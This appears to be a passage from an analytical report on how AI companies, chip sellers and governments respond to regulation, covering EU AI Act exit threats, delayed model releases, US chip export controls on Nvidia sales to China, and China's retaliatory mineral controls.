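Threats like this take little effort to make, and they can benefit even a company that would never leave. If a warning has a one in ten chance of persuading lawmakers to drop a requirement that would cost the company $60 million a year, its expected value is $6 million a year. Suppose that 5 percent of companies would leave under a bill, and that 80 percent of those companies and 50 percent of the others threaten to. Then about 8 percent of the companies that make the threat would leave, so hearing a company make it should raise a forecaster's estimate that the company will leave only slightly, from 5 percent to about 8 percent.

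A threat can also change the law, which makes it hard to judge afterward whether the company was bluffing. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, publicly responded to Altman's threat by saying the rules "cannot be bargained" (ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*), and The Decoder (2023) reported that a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law refused to be "blackmailed." But the final Act gave general-purpose models their own duties instead of classing them all as high risk, which was close to what OpenAI wanted. Other companies and several governments had also lobbied for lighter rules, so Altman's threat may have made little difference. Either way, OpenAI stayed under a different law from the one he had objected to.

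For the same reason, a long record of companies staying can't show whether they will stay under the next law. The laws most likely to drive companies out may never pass, or lawmakers may soften them first, so the record consists mainly of laws that companies could tolerate. The Fort Knox table has the same kind of gap, since it includes no years without guards. Even if a forecaster had ten comparable laws and no company had left under any of them, the chance of an exit under the next could be as high as 26 percent, because at that rate ten stays in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time.

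### Predictions and outcomes

The table separates full exit from delayed release, reduced features (fewer than the company offers elsewhere) and refusal of a voluntary commitment. It includes two disputes about news on Facebook because the same company responded differently to similar laws.

| Date and speaker | Kind of response | What the speaker said | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
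| August 2020, Facebook (now Meta) | Reduced features | It would block news in Australia if a law made it bargain with publishers | It blocked news in February 2021 and restored it after the government amended the bill | About a week |
| March 2023, Italy's data protection authority | Temporary exit | OpenAI must stop processing Italian users' data | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then made changes and returned | Four weeks |
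| March 2023, Meta | Reduced features | It would end news in Canada if a similar law passed | It began removing news in August 2023 | More than two years |
| May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI | Full exit | OpenAI could leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act | OpenAI stayed, and the final Act differed from the draft | He reversed the threat after two days |
| June 2024, Apple | Delayed release | Apple Intelligence would not reach EU iPhones that year | It arrived around the start of April 2025 | About five months after the American release |
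| July 2024, Meta | Reduced features | Its multimodal Llama models would not be available in the EU | Meta withheld them, and later Llama 4 | At least until April 2025 |
| August 2024, Jason Kwon of OpenAI | Full exit | SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California | The governor vetoed the bill | Never tested |
| July 2025, Joel Kaplan of Meta | Refusal of a voluntary commitment | Meta would not sign the EU's code of practice | Meta didn't sign, and it stayed in the EU | Still unsigned when the AI Act's duties for models began in August 2025 |
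| June 2026, Apple | Delayed release | Siri AI would not come to EU iPhones and iPads with that year's software | Apple withheld it | Still missing in early November 2026 |

Firms withdrew less than forecasts based on the threat of full exit had predicted, but more than forecasts that dismissed every warning as a bluff had predicted, because Meta and Apple did withhold the products they had named. Apple and Meta had announced what they would do with a particular product within months, while Altman had described what OpenAI might do if it failed to comply with a law that didn't exist yet.

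### Exits from Italy and California

At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for training on so much personal information. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access on April 28 with clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a check on users' ages. Altman's warning about leaving the whole EU came less than a month after OpenAI had made these changes to get back into one member state.

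The Californian predictions concerned SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, submit to audits and be able to shut their models down. Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that it would slow innovation and drive talent away. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it covered any developer doing business in California, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters to Texas. Moving therefore wouldn't have changed the compliance costs in the participation condition. Wiener's reply is weaker against the worry that founders would start fewer companies in California, since they may decide where to start a company based on how they expect the state to treat them in future.

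Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco since then, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law. But SB 53 mainly requires transparency and has none of the earlier bill's requirements for audits and shutdown. The companies' behavior under SB 53 therefore can't show what they would have done under SB 1047, and the warnings about that bill remain untested.

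### Meta's and Apple's products in Europe

In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which work with images as well as text, in the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable. At the time, it was in a dispute with the Irish privacy regulator over training AI on Europeans' posts. The license for the first of these models, that September, excluded people and companies based in the EU but let them use products that others had built with the models. Meta continued to offer text-only models in the EU. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Llama 4 came out everywhere except Europe, and that Meta's chatbots reached the EU 18 months after the United States.

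Other laws seem to have mattered more in such delays than the AI Act, which people often blame. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, traces Meta's delay to the GDPR. It also describes an OpenAI feature that reached Europe late, a delay the press linked to the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions. That ban applies only in workplaces and schools, and OpenAI released the feature across the EU in October 2024.

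Apple's delays concern the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, came to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later. The update that brought it to Europe also added French, German, Italian and Spanish. Even without the DMA, many Europeans would therefore have waited just as long for a version in their own language, so a forecaster who attributed all five months to the law would overestimate its effect.

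In June 2026, Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Apple said the European Commission's interpretation of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) would force it to give rival assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual rollout over 18 months. A Commission spokesman said nothing in the DMA prevented a launch and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption.

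Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* says Europeans will get the assistant on Macs and Vision headsets. This fits Apple's explanation that the DMA caused the delay, because the Commission has applied the DMA's platform duties to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to the Mac's. Unfinished software may also have contributed to the delay. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) notes that many languages, including German, were still missing from the test version, and guesses that Apple always planned the European launch for spring 2027.

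Apple may also have been bargaining. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, reports that critics saw the announcement as deliberate pressure on the EU. Three weeks later, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the dispute with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, in a video call (Stanciuc, 2026, in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). CEPA, a think tank, reports that many European policymakers believed companies were making a political point with earlier delays, while the companies said they were being prudent. The companies may have had both motives. A delay costs a company sales, so it is better evidence than a speech would be that the company finds the rule expensive. But if the delay might also soften the rule, that possible gain is part of A, and a company may delay a product that it could profitably release under the current rule.

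### Refusing the code of practice

The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the code is voluntary and that Mistral, a French developer, reportedly committed to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said Meta would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

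Meta still had to comply with the Act after refusing to sign the code. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way and may face closer scrutiny. Meta could therefore avoid commitments it disliked while keeping its European business. A forecaster who treated the refusal as a step toward leaving Europe would have been wrong, at least so far.

### Why Meta restored news in Australia but not in Canada

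The Australian bill would have made Facebook and Google negotiate payments to news publishers, with an arbitrator deciding if they couldn't agree. Facebook blocked news on February 18, 2021, and succeeded in getting the law softened. Five days later, the government agreed that the treasurer would have to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers, and give the platform a month's notice, before applying the law to it. Facebook restored news on February 26 and signed deals with several publishers. The government then left Facebook outside the arbitration rules.

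Canada passed a similar law in June 2023. A forecaster who relied on the Australian case would have expected a short block followed by a compromise, but Meta's removal of news lasted. Meta said news made up less than 3 percent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, so it had little to lose. Meta had also seen Canada borrow from the Australian law, and California was considering its own bill. Paying in Canada could have encouraged more governments to demand payment, which would make c × L larger than in 2021.

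The Canadian law also lacked the discretion that had let Facebook avoid the Australian law's obligations. Two cases can't show how much each difference mattered. Google had threatened to remove news in Canada too, but it agreed in November 2023 to pay publishers C$100 million a year. News is probably worth more to a search engine than to a social network, because people use search engines to look for particular information. The participation condition may therefore hold for only some of the companies covered by the same law.

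### Counting the releases that nobody remembers

Lists of famous delays are a poor guide to how common delays are, because models that arrive in Europe on time rarely make the news. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, avoids this problem by examining all 375 language models it identified from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent arrived in the EU later than in the United States or not at all, as did 7 percent in the UK. For Meta, the EU figure was about 26 percent. A forecaster who remembered mainly Meta's Llama models would therefore expect far too many delays from the other companies.

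GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. The 68 cases appear to count the EU and the UK separately. If the same share holds for the EU alone, regulation was the main reason that about 9 percent of releases were delayed or withheld. Nine of the 68 cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing languages. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model.

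The delays also rarely kept people in the EU from using the best model available. GovAI identified the best model at each point using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall measure of model ability. The EU lacked full access to the top-ranked model only once, when the Claude 3 Opus web app arrived 71 days late, though software developers could use the model from the first day. Users can sometimes get around a delay by hiding their location. Fortune (2025) describes guides that told Europeans how to reach blocked tools this way, including OpenAI's video generator, Sora.

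Small companies can drop features without anyone outside noticing, so someone who selectively remembers Altman's reversal and OpenAI's continued presence in California may make the opposite mistake and conclude that rules never deprive users of anything. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of developers at small European technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60 percent had not. GovAI's count would leave out all of these changes, and it doesn't cover Apple. It is also based on public explanations, and a company with an unfinished product may prefer to blame a regulator.

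It would also be a mistake to carry the 11 percent forward, because delays became less common over time. None of the models the four companies released publicly in the first five months of 2026 reached Europe late. GovAI suggests that the companies had built up their compliance teams and regulators had clarified how privacy law applies to language models. It now thinks American national security restrictions may be the greater obstacle for Europeans, because export controls led Anthropic to pull its Fable and Mythos models.

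### Since enforcement of the AI Act began

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models*). By early December, no major developer was known to have withdrawn or delayed a model in response. Apple had still not released Siri AI on European iPhones, but it had announced that delay two months before the new powers began and blamed the Digital Markets Act.

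Four months is a short test, especially if developers don't yet expect strict enforcement. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of how slowly the Commission was enforcing the Act and how few resources it had. The EU had also amended the law on July 8 to simplify its implementation (see the legal references in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). There is no good evidence that threats to leave caused that change, but developers who stayed in August faced an easier law than the one passed in 2024. The first large fine, or the first order restricting a leading model, would change what developers expect from the Commission, and some that have stayed might then delay their next release.

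## How chip sellers and buyers respond to export controls

Since August 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Most of these chips come from Nvidia, a Californian company that designs them and pays other firms to make them. Sellers and buyers have three lawful ways to soften a control: trading before it starts, redesigning chips to fall just inside the limit, and getting more work out of the chips they already have. A forecast that subtracts the banned chips from last year's sales leaves out all three. (Some chips also reach China through illegal trade, which official sales figures miss.)

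### Buying before the ban

Suppose a Chinese company will need a chip in a year's time. The chip costs $25,000 today. Buying it now ties up money, and the chip loses value as newer ones come out. If these costs come to 25 percent of the price, holding the chip for a year costs $6,250. But if a ban arrives first and the company has no chip, it loses $20,000 in profit. It should buy now if

chance of a ban × loss from lacking the chip > cost of holding it

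If the company thinks the chance of a ban is 50 percent, the left side is 50% × $20,000, or $10,000, so it buys early. It would wait only if it put the chance below about 31 percent. Economists call it an *anticipation effect* when people change their behavior before a policy starts because they expect it.

Stockpiling before a ban distorts sales figures both before and after it. Suppose that Chinese companies need 100,000 chips a quarter, and that for two quarters before a ban they buy 150,000 and store the extra. The ban then ends all sales. An analyst who compares the last quarter before the ban with the first one after it sees sales fall by 150,000, and concludes that the ban will deprive China of 600,000 chips over a year. But the companies need only 400,000 chips that year and have 100,000 in storage, so they fall 300,000 short. If the government had dropped the ban at the last minute,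 sales would still have fallen from 150,000 to zero for a quarter while the companies used up their stock.

The American government has tried to stop buyers from stockpiling ahead of export controls by giving little notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first general rule on AI chips in October 2022. When companies complained that they needed more time to prepare, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let buyers in China acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

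Buyers can still order early when they only suspect that a stricter rule is coming. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $1 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery that year and $4 billion for delivery in 2024. The United States issued a stricter rule in October 2023, before the second batch was due. Fear of a ban can therefore increase orders much more than it increases deliveries before the ban.

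### Redesigning chips to fit the limit

On August 26, 2022, the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100. *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (Tom's Hardware, 2022) reports the company's forecast of the possible loss that quarter. Nvidia said in its filing that it would lose these sales if customers didn't want its alternative products or if licenses didn't come in time. Customers did want the alternatives, and in November Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that sales of other products to China had largely made up for the loss.

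The October rule made this easy because it covered a chip only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it works on. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* gives the second limit as the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

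Nvidia kept the same processing performance but slowed the links between chips. The A800 is an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 is an H100 with the same reduction. Slower links matter most in training large models, when thousands of chips constantly exchange results, and don't affect tasks that fit on one chip.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
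|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | License required since August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | On sale from late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | License required since August 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | On sale until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | On sale from 2024, license required since April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Limited licensed sales in 2026 |

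In October 2023, BIS dropped the limit on link speed, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a license. It also limited *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Hughes Hubbard, a law firm, explains that this was meant to stop companies from matching a banned chip by buying a larger number of small ones. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling some chips just below the main limit.

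Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also stayed below these lower limits, which began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a performance density of at least 3.2. The H20 scores 2,368 and has a density of about 2.9. This kind of bunching is easy to see because Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications.

The export rule limited processing power, and Nvidia sold the Chinese market the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's performance score but reads its memory faster. Memory speed often determines how fast a model generates answers, so the H20 could compete with the H100 at running models even though it was much worse at training them.

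In November 2023, Nvidia forecast that its sales to China would fall significantly but that growth elsewhere would make up for it (Fortune (2023)). China's share of Nvidia's data center revenue did drop at first, from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage by February 2024 (Fortune (2024)). But a forecaster who extended the slump would have missed the effect of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. Sales of all Nvidia products billed to China and Hong Kong rose from $10.3 billion in the year to January 2024 to $17.1 billion in the year after. The control may still have held sales back, since China's share of the company's total revenue fell from 17 to 13 percent.

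### The H20 ban of April 2025

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license as well. This time the requirement was based on memory speed and link speed, which Nvidia had kept high. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had promised to buy. It had first expected the charge to be up to $5.5 billion, but it reused some of the materials.

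Nvidia's revenue forecast for the following quarter allowed for a loss of $8 billion in H20 sales, according to *Q1-2026 Earnings Call* (2025), a summary by the financial data company Alpha Spread. Using that figure to estimate the cost of the ban assumes that Chinese companies would have kept ordering at the pace of early 2025, which was unusually fast. Without the ban, Nvidia would have sold $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter when it took effect, while its total sales billed to China and Hong Kong averaged $4.3 billion a quarter in the previous year.

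Chinese companies had two reasons to order more chips: they could see that another ban was possible, and they needed more chips to run R1, the popular model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released in January. If a third of the expected $8 billion came from purchases that buyers had brought forward, the ban cost Nvidia about $5.3 billion that quarter, and the other $2.7 billion would soon have disappeared anyway. Nobody can check that share. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold no H20s to China that quarter, which confirms that the ban worked but doesn't show how much buyers would have bought without it.

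A reader could make the same mistake with the company's later accounts. Figures in Nvidia (2026) imply that sales to customers with headquarters in China fell from $9.7 billion in the quarter of the ban to $4.0 billion in the next. These figures cover every product, including chips for use outside China. Even without that problem, the fall would be a poor measure of the ban's effect, because the earlier quarter probably included stockpiling.

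### What DeepSeek did with the H800

A company that can't buy more chips can try to use the ones it has more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and estimates the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That cost excludes earlier research and experiments.

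V3 is a *mixture of experts*, a model divided into many parts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which greatly reduces the calculation needed. But the parts sit on different chips and have to exchange data, so the H800's slow links were a serious obstacle. DeepSeek's engineers limited each piece of text to parts on at most four machines, reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data, and scheduled the transfers to run during calculations. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of the usual 16-bit ones.

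People disagree about whether the controls caused these gains. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had been the ban on advanced chips, never money. The company's later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), connects some of its design choices to the H800's reduced link speed. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was roughly on that trend. Amodei supports export controls, so he had a reason to play down the idea that they had backfired. Google's researchers, however, had published large mixture-of-experts models before the United States controlled any of these chips.

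DeepSeek's paper on V2, the model before V3, reports that training V2 took 172,800 H800 chip-hours per trillion tokens, 43 percent less than the 300,600 an older DeepSeek model needed. Both models faced the same slow links between chips. The saving came from a better design, which would have been just as useful on unrestricted chips, though scarcity may have made DeepSeek search harder for it. Most likely, the controls caused DeepSeek's work on moving data between chips, and most of the other savings would have come anyway.

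A forecast of Chinese AI that counts chips and holds efficiency fixed will be wrong. Suppose a control halves a developer's chip supply in a year when everyone learns to do three times as much with each chip. The developer can then do 1.5 times as much as before, rather than the half that the forecast predicted. Its foreign rivals can do three times as much, so the control still puts it behind by a factor of two. To offset the control, the developer would need to improve its efficiency by twice the factor its rivals do and keep them from copying its methods, but DeepSeek published many of its own.

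V3 is also weak evidence about the effects of the rules that came after the H800. DeepSeek could legally buy that chip, which calculates as fast as an H100, until October 2023. A developer limited to H20s would be held back by slower calculation, which better scheduling of data transfers can't fix.

### What buyers and sellers learn from reversals

In July 2025, three months after stopping H20 sales, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume them (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, Nvidia forecast up to $5 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter if geopolitical issues receded (Fortune, 2025). The forecast depended on Chinese companies ordering much as they had in the spring once Washington allowed the sales. They bought about $50 million of the chips. The Chinese government was discouraging purchases, and Alpha Spread attributes the weak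 orders to geopolitical issues and increasing competition.

Buyers also had reason to doubt that the permission would last. Like Lucas's temporary tax credit, a chip license that may soon end gives buyers a reason to buy sooner. But it also makes them less willing to build a business on the chip, which can reduce sales by more than the early purchases add.

Suppose a Chinese company earns $20 million a year more with Nvidia's chips than with domestic ones. If a ban comes before it has rewritten its software for domestic chips, it loses $60 million. It should rely on Nvidia only if the chance of a ban in the coming year is below one third. Between October 2022 and April 2025, the American government twice banned the chips that Nvidia had designed for China. A buyer who expected bans to continue at that rate would put the chance of another within a year at about 55 percent, and would switch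 to domestic chips. The same license could therefore lead to large sales in 2024 and small ones in 2025, even if the Chinese government had not intervened.

Reversals also change the seller's choices. Nvidia keeps about 75 percent of its revenue after production costs, so a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. If the chip has no other buyer, Nvidia gains $75 when the license holds and loses $25 when it doesn't, so production is worthwhile unless the chance of a ban exceeds 75 percent. But if Nvidia's suppliers are working at full capacity and another customer would pay the same price for a different chip, the Chinese order adds no profit, and even a small risk of a ban is a reason to serve the other customer.

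The H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, shows how far both sides had adjusted. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the United States had cleared sales to more than 10 companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports (MLex, *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay*, 2026). In July, the American official responsible for export controls told Congress that exports had been minimal (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

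Nvidia took a charge of $0.4 billion for H200 stock and supplies it didn't expect to need. H200s bound for China had to go through the United States for inspection, which made them subject to a 25 percent tariff. Nvidia said it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers, so a sale to China was worth less to it than a sale elsewhere at the same price.

In August 2026, Nvidia assumed it would earn no revenue from data center computing chips in China the following quarter. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there that quarter, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. Those sales were about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. A year earlier, the company had expected billions and received almost nothing. Nvidia's assumption may have reflected caution toward investors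 more than a prediction, but a forecaster who relied on it would have missed a change in what customers were able and willing to buy.

On November 17, Kress, by then acting chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and that its forecasts included no further sales.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese developers can also rent chips in data centers abroad. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports signs that every leading Chinese model was trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which cannot legally be exported to China. It cites an export lawyer who thinks the training may have taken place outside the country. An estimate of Chinese computing power based on chips shipped to China would leave out computing done abroad.

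An American rule in force since November 19 requires a license for advanced chips that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data center is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined performance score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The rule counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one large system over several buildings. An operator could still serve Chinese customers from unconnected sites that are each below the threshold. Such sites would be of little use for training the largest models but might be enough for running smaller ones. The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

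Technopolis News reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, or 10 to 14 percent of revenue at the latest quarter's pace. Nvidia would lose this much overall only if nobody else bought the chips. Kress expects other customers to buy them, because Nvidia has a backlog of orders for its newer chips. In 2023, growth elsewhere did make up for lost Chinese sales. The forecast is therefore a better estimate of how much business will have to move to other customers than of how much Nvidia will lose.

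Data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19 to get a license to continue. A Chinese developer that expects to lose access in February has a reason to do its training runs earlier. If developers do this, their use of foreign data centers will be unusually high this winter, and an analyst who compares winter use with spring use will overestimate the rule's effect.

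## How states retaliate against technology controls

A government facing a chip control can impose a *counter-control*, a restriction made in response to another state's, such as a ban on exporting a metal. It can also change demand at home by paying for substitutes or telling its companies not to buy the foreign product. A forecast that treats the country as a passive buyer leaves out both responses.

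Suppose Chinese companies would buy $10 billion of American chips a year, and a control blocks $6 billion of those sales. A forecaster who assumes Beijing won't respond expects sales of $4 billion under the control and $10 billion again if it ends. If Beijing steers half of the permitted purchases to Chinese suppliers, sales fall to $2 billion under the control and recover only to $5 billion when it ends. A Chinese counter-control would also impose costs on other American companies, such as makers of radar parts, and chip sales don't reflect those costs.

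### China's measures since 2023

China first responded formally to the American chip rules of October 2022 by filing a complaint with the World Trade Organization that December. Its restrictions on minerals began the next year.

| Announced | Measure | Whom it affects | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Export licenses for gallium and germanium | Buyers in all countries | In force |
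| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Buyers in the United States | On hold until January 27, 2027, except for military buyers |
| April 2025 | Export licenses for seven rare earths | Buyers in all countries | In force |
| July to September 2025 | Official pressure not to buy certain Nvidia chips | Chinese companies | Import licenses case by case |
| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods containing Chinese ones | Buyers in all countries | On hold until January 10, 2027 |
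| October 2026 | Draft controls on 23 AI technologies | Chinese exporters | Not final, but exporters must register some transfers |

Gallium and germanium are minor metals used in specialized chips, radar, fiber optics and infrared lenses. When China began requiring licenses to export them, a commerce ministry spokeswoman said the rule was meant to protect national security and targeted no particular country (Xinhua, 2023). But SMM (2023) quoted Wei Jianguo, a former vice minister of commerce, as calling it "just the beginning of China's countermeasures." The law firm Winston & Strawn also described it as a response to chip controls by the United States and its allies, in *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023). China announced the rule nine months after the American controls but three days after the Netherlands published its own limits on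 chipmaking machines. The evidence for retaliation is fairly good, although Wei no longer spoke for the government and China at first approved most license applications.

The evidence of retaliation is strongest for China's December 3, 2024 ban on critical mineral exports to the United States. Washington had announced its third round of chip controls a day earlier, according to Trivium China's *Beijing bans critical mineral exports to US* (2024). The official notice, MOFCOM (2024), cites national security and international obligations such as nonproliferation. Those reasons don't explain why selling gallium to civilian buyers became unacceptable that day, or why it became unacceptable only for American buyers. According to CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*, China had never before aimed mineral restrictions at the United States alone.

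China also gave security reasons when it began requiring licenses to export some rare earths in April 2025. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of them essential for strong magnets. China imposed the requirement two days after President Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, so it was probably responding to the tariffs rather than to a technology control. A forecaster who counted the requirement as a harm caused by the chip rules would probably be attributing it to the wrong policy.

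China's October 2025 controls on rare earths are harder to classify as retaliation. Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, and China's commerce ministry soon listed that rule among its complaints. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea, both governments suspended their new rules for a year, which suggests that China had wanted something to bargain with. But the controls covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Officials are unlikely to have designed such a system in ten days, so they had probably prepared it earlier and chosen when to use it.

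China has since extended its suspensions by only two months at a time. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the China specialist Bonnie Glaser as saying that the new dates roughly match the end of the tariff truce. China announced the extension for gallium and germanium on November 24, five days after the American rule on remote access to chips took effect. It could easily have let the ban return then but apparently valued the trade talks more, which suggests that not every American control automatically leads to a counter-control.

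There is little evidence that China's draft list of October 16, 2026, is retaliation for any American measure. It would prohibit or restrict the export of 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministry also said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software on its own.

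China's draft export rules seem meant to keep technologies in which China now leads, much as the United States does with chips, rather than to retaliate. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and that the draft exempts technology that is already public. A government trying to hurt American companies would probably not have started with solar panels or exempted open-source technology.

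### Telling Chinese companies not to buy

When Washington let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. If he was right, a retaliatory Chinese control helped end an American control after three months. A forecaster who expects a control to last for years should allow for the possibility that retaliation will end it sooner.

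Beijing then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing proposals by American lawmakers to make advanced chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

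The officials cited security, and the American proposals gave them some grounds for concern. The Financial Times also reported that Lutnick had offended Chinese leaders by saying that the United States wasn't selling China even its third-best chips. But in 2015, long before the United States restricted AI chips, China had set targets for making more of its own chips, and by 2025 its companies had domestic products to switch to. Retaliation is only one of several plausible motives.

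Whatever the motive, the pressure came after Washington loosened its control, when a passive buyer would have ordered more. The pressure helps explain why Nvidia's H20 sales that autumn fell far short of its forecast.

### What a gallium and germanium ban would cost

In November 2024, two weeks before China's ban, the US Geological Survey published *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that such a ban would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. Gallium alone accounted for $3.1 billion, or about 0.013 percent of GDP.

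Their calculation assumes that all of China's net exports stop for a year, to every country. It first subtracts whatever stocks and spare capacity elsewhere can replace. It then finds the price at which the remaining supply meets demand, using past data on how buyers and producers respond to prices. For gallium, the demand side is

share of supply lost = 1 − (new price / old price)^(−0.53)

where 0.53 is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The price settles at about 2.6 times its old level, and the rest of the world gets 39.5 percent less gallium. Nassar and colleagues assume that supply to the United States falls by the same percentage. They put this loss into a table of what 405 American industries buy from one another, and look for the pattern of production closest to the old one that the remaining gallium allows. Lost production causes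 about 94 percent of the fall in GDP, and higher gallium prices cause the rest.

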